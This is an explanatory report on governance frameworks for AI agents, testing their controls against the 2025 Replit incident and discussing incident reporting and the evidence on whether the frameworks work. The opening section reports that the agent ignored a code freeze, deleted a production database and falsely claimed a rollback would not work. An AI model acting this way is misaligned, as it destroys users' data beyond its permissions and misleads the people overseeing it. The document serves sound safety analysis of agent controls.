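In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database, the live one an application depends on. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using the agent to build an application from plain-language instructions and documented the experiment on X. By his account, he had told it to make no changes without permission during a code freeze, but it ran a destructive command anyway. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. The agent told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but he tried one and recovered the data.

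Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted production data during development. He called this unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, and Masad said it was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it change their code. He also said users could restore a whole project from Replit's backups.

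Most of the frameworks came out after the incident, so applying them to it is a test in hindsight.

| Recommendation | Who makes it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| No write access to sensitive databases unless the task strictly requires it | IMDA | Would have prevented the deletion |
| Isolate agents to limit the damage from a failure | Six agencies | Would have prevented it, if the production database was outside the agent's environment |
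| Human approval before deleting a database or critical records | IMDA and six agencies | Would probably have prevented it, if the system enforced the approval |
| Explicit "do-not-do" rules | Six agencies | Lemkin had given such a rule, and it failed |
| Compare the agent's reports with system records | Six agencies | Could have exposed the false claim about the rollback |
| A fast kill switch | Agentic Trust Framework | Little, because the deletion could finish before anyone reacted |
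| Cryptographic identity | IMDA, six agencies and Microsoft | None, because the right agent was acting under its own identity |
| Signature checks on outside components | Microsoft | None, because no attacker was involved |

The first two rows closely match what Replit did afterwards. Separating the databases is a structural control, and it would have worked however the model interpreted the code freeze. The instruction to change nothing was a prompt-layer control. The agencies recommend hard limits alongside their "do-not-do" rules, but a company that adopted only the written rules would have been no better protected than Lemkin was.

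Requiring approval is less certain to have prevented the deletion than the first two controls. Lemkin had forbidden changes and would presumably have refused a clear request to delete the database, but a request might have shown him only a technical command. IMDA warns that people who build software this way may lack the engineering expertise to review what an agent produces.

The incident also tests IMDA's rule that the deployer is accountable. Lemkin was both the deployer and the user, while Replit supplied the agent and the environment it worked in. He could have kept valuable data out of the experiment, but Replit was in a much better position to separate the databases for all its customers. IMDA's advice to ask vendors for control features would have helped only if he had known to ask for separate databases.

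For investigating such failures, the six agencies recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), a method that looks for causes across a whole system instead of blaming one part. An investigator using it here would ask why an agent doing development work could reach live data, and why the code freeze existed only as text. Asking why the model broke the freeze is less useful, because the answer wouldn't protect the next customer from a different mistake.

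Microsoft's first taxonomy had described a very similar failure three months before the incident, in which a database agent deletes old entries to make room for new ones, but publishing the risk didn't ensure that a vendor would build the control.

### Telling people outside the company

IMDA recommends internal reporting mechanisms for agent failures and wants users to have a human contact. It doesn't advise companies to report incidents to a regulator, a security agency or other affected businesses. The six agencies encourage organisations to share threat intelligence with trusted partners, and the Australian edition ends with a telephone number for reporting cyber security incidents. The agencies don't specify which agent failures to report or how quickly.

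These gaps matter most when an agent damages someone else's system. If the accounts-payable agent changed records in a supplier's portal, the supplier might not notice for weeks. Privacy law or a contract may require the company to notify the supplier, but neither might cover a changed delivery date. The company should decide in advance who will contact the other business, and should send it the relevant log entries so it can undo the changes.

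Poor incident reporting also weakens the frameworks by making them harder to improve. The six agencies acknowledge that threat intelligence about agents is still developing and that existing frameworks may miss attacks unique to agents. They say that OWASP's list for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, focus on the model's vulnerabilities. Yet they recommend OWASP's work and ATLAS for threat modelling, and their reading list includes OWASP's newer list for agents. No complete catalogue exists, so companies have to use an incomplete one.

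### Evidence on adoption and effectiveness

IMDA and the six agencies cite no study of whether organisations that follow their advice have fewer incidents, and they don't report how many organisations follow it. Companies' feedback to IMDA on version 1.0 shows interest but not adoption, since a company can comment on a framework without using it.

IMDA's case studies are the closest thing to evidence from practice, and they show that companies can build many of the recommended controls. The benefits they quantify are mostly savings in time or money. For example, Cyber Sierra's agent cut a task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes, and Dayos saved on licences. None of the case studies compares the number of incidents before and after the company adopted the framework.

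The selection of cases is also likely to be favourable, because IMDA invites organisations to submit examples that demonstrate one of the framework's four dimensions, and a company whose agent had deleted a customer's records would have little reason to submit one. Some of the practices are also older than the framework. GovTech began its phased rollout in October 2025, three months before version 1.0 came out, so the framework can't have caused it. Collecting existing practices is a reasonable way to write guidance, but it doesn't test whether the guidance works.

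A proper test of whether following a framework reduces incidents would be difficult. Suppose 2% of companies with agents have a serious incident each year, and following a framework halves that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a one-year study would need about 2,300 companies that follow the framework and as many that don't. Companies that follow a framework may also differ in other ways, such as having larger security teams. And because they keep better logs, they may discover more of their own incidents and appear less safe than companies that don't look for incidents.

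Testing individual controls is more practical. A company could run the same 500 tasks twice on copies of its systems, with and without permission for the agent to write to production data, and count the damaging actions and unfinished tasks each time. The six agencies call for better tests of this kind and for organisations to share the results. They warn that current evaluations only partly reflect real conditions, so a good result would be evidence for a control, but not proof that it works everywhere.
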